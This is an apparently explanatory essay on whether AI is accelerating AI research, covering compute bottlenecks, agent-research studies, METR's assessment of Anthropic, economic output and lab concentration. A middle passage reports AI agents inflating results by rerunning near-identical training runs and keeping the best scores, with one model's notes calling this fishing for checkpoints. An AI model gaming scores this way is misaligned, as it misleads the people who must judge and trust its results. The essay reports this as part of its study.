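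Davidson thinks this correction is probably too small to matter much, given how he supposes companies measure their progress. But in his example it lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. The real correction could be much smaller, and he asks AI companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a thousand extra agents may just spend their time waiting for chips. How much they could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, extra thinking can't replace a missing experiment at all. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage. If labour and experiments start out equally important and the number of chips stays fixed, more labour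 would speed up research by these amounts:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave 2.58, suggesting that a shortage of chips would not slow agents for long, but their other model gave −0.10, effectively zero, suggesting that it would stop the loop almost at once.

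The two results differ because they count research computing in different units. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of computing falls to a hundredth, and laboratories respond by giving each researcher 10,000 times as much of it. They seem very willing to switch to the cheaper input, so σ looks high. But suppose the biggest models also take 10,000 times as much computing to train. A researcher who has to test ideas at nearly full size can run only as many experiments as before, and each one now costs 100 times more. The laboratories pay for them anyway instead of hiring more researchers, so σ looks like zero.

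Which model is right therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. Davidson's point that some algorithms only help at large scale suggests that they sometimes don't. On the other hand, better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Data from four companies, nearly all of it from before agents did much research, can't settle the question. An early speed-up won't settle it quickly either, because the results for σ = 1 and σ = 2 are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, although they differ eightfold with a thousand times as much.

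### Agents as researchers

The feedback loop is complete only when agents can do all the research, including coming up with the ideas. Epoch AI tested this by asking agents to invent a method for the later stages of training a model that would match a recently published human technique. In that technique, which the agents had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, but this fell to 15 per cent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

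Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of twenty identical runs will be nearly two points above average, even though the method hasn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

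*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that, unlike that single task, had no score at the end. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents did the engineering without help and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they soon dropped these because of tests on poor or artificial data. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of changing course. They also stopped with more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent.

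Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents' failure to use their time and money might be easier to fix than a lack of ideas, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on their early conclusions. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

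In the meantime, people can have the ideas and agents can do the rest. But if half of the work still depends on people, the whole can go at most twice as fast, according to Amdahl's law. Kwa, a researcher at the American AI evaluation non-profit METR, makes the same point about AI that speeds up only a researcher's programming.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research comes from an outside investigation of a single company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress on a scale that combines many tests of ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast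 since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain it. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether the 80 per cent estimate is right.

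If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it would have to help researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and on how well its algorithms use that computing. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, tripling the output with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally put their speed-up at about twelve times.

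Her calculation assumes σ = 1. If extra labour replaced experiments less easily (a lower σ), researchers would need an even larger boost to produce the same acceleration, and at σ = 0 no boost would be enough. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, chips can't so far have been as strict a bottleneck as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts. Perhaps Anthropic's models sped up because the company had the same breakthrough OpenAI had a year or so earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's later speedup was of a similar size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*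 dates the earlier change to April 2024, after which the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast. If AI agents had since doubled the pace again for the whole field, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

If Anthropic caught up with a method its rival already had, its progress should continue along a steeper but straight line, whereas the line should keep bending upwards if better models are speeding up the work on their successors. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include a November model, still unreleased, that scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. One more point can't show whether the line is bending, even with a jump that large.

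A small pilot experiment gives some direct support to the idea of a loop. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Better models seem to make people faster at this kind of work, as the loop requires. The gain would also have to carry over to tasks without a clear score, which the pilot didn't test.

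*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If AI gives researchers a constant tenfold boost, progress will eventually fall back towards its old pace as ideas become harder to find. The boost has to keep growing to sustain even twice the old pace.

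### More ability, not much more output

AI has changed the wider economy much less than it has changed AI research. American companies now spend about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them. Yet *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the expansion has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and an imported chip adds equally to imports and investment, so GDP stays the same. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent, because people who feel richer spend more.

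These figures measure spending rather than what AI can do, and would be about the same if the data centres were built but never used. The benefits of using AI should appear in productivity, where Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, finds signs that are "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues also found a small effect so far, based mostly on evidence available in June. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

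In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he expected American productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley imagine. At 2.5 per cent, output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47, which would be excellent for living standards but far from a singularity. At 10 per cent, it would double in a little over seven years.

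A feedback loop could exist inside the laboratories even if output is growing slowly. Furman thinks only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect organisations to take time to do so. Test scores may also exaggerate how useful the models are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of abilities.

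Output also matters to the loop that Alexander described, because the chips have to be paid for. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. A change in each company's share of the total could produce this pattern without growth feeding on itself. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, and that Anthropic has become a larger share of the total. Suppose one company earns 4 billion dollars and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns 1 billion and grows ten times. Their combined revenue grows 4.8 times in the first year and 6.2 times in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total would accelerate only until the faster company made up nearly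 all of it.

### Acceleration inside a few companies

If a runaway begins, it will probably be in the data centres of a few companies, which have the best models, the chips for experiments and the records of what has already failed. Even if one company's agents work in data centres on three continents, the company decides what they work on, so they meet only half the definition of distributed intelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public has little idea what happens in these data centres. It proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing.

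The claim would then depend very little on the premise about reach. A planetary network could supply customers and data, but progress could accelerate without it. A farmer who pays for an AI assistant to identify blight helps buy chips for the company's research, but has no say in that research and adds nothing to the shared record that Heylighen's network relied on.

The case that more organisations could use AI to do AI research starts with how little computing training may need. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had supposed. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could train such a model in about a month. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the same result will take 1/216 as much computing in three years, or about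 460 chips for a month. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips would therefore fail, though a reply to the post notes that the most powerful Claude models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

Outsiders with enough chips can also improve a model by training it further, if its developer has published the weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open models that predict text equally well, and found that newer ones still gained in overall ability about half as fast as the best open models did. The rest of their training and the way they use extra thinking time probably explain most of this gain. So a large share of progress comes from work that outsiders can do if they can pay for it. OpenRSI, a project with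 partners at several American universities, aims to keep research on self-improving AI open to more people. Each attempt at one of its sample tasks takes 18,432 hours of H100 time, or about eight days on a hundred chips. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but far less than it takes to train a leading model.

AI companies also benefit from work done outside them. Academics and rival laboratories publish methods that anyone can use, and users around the world find faults that a company's own staff would miss. A company that relied only on its own agents would lose these contributions. A worldwide community could therefore remain involved in AI progress even if the fastest steps took place privately within companies.

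A globally distributed intelligence's share of AI capability would probably shrink if progress accelerated. Suppose open models stay six months behind the leading company. If abilities double every six months, the company's models are twice as capable as the open ones. If abilities doubled every month, the same delay would make the company's models 64 times as capable. Open developers would have to copy each advance within a month to stay as close as they are now, and the companies have good reason to make that difficult. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".
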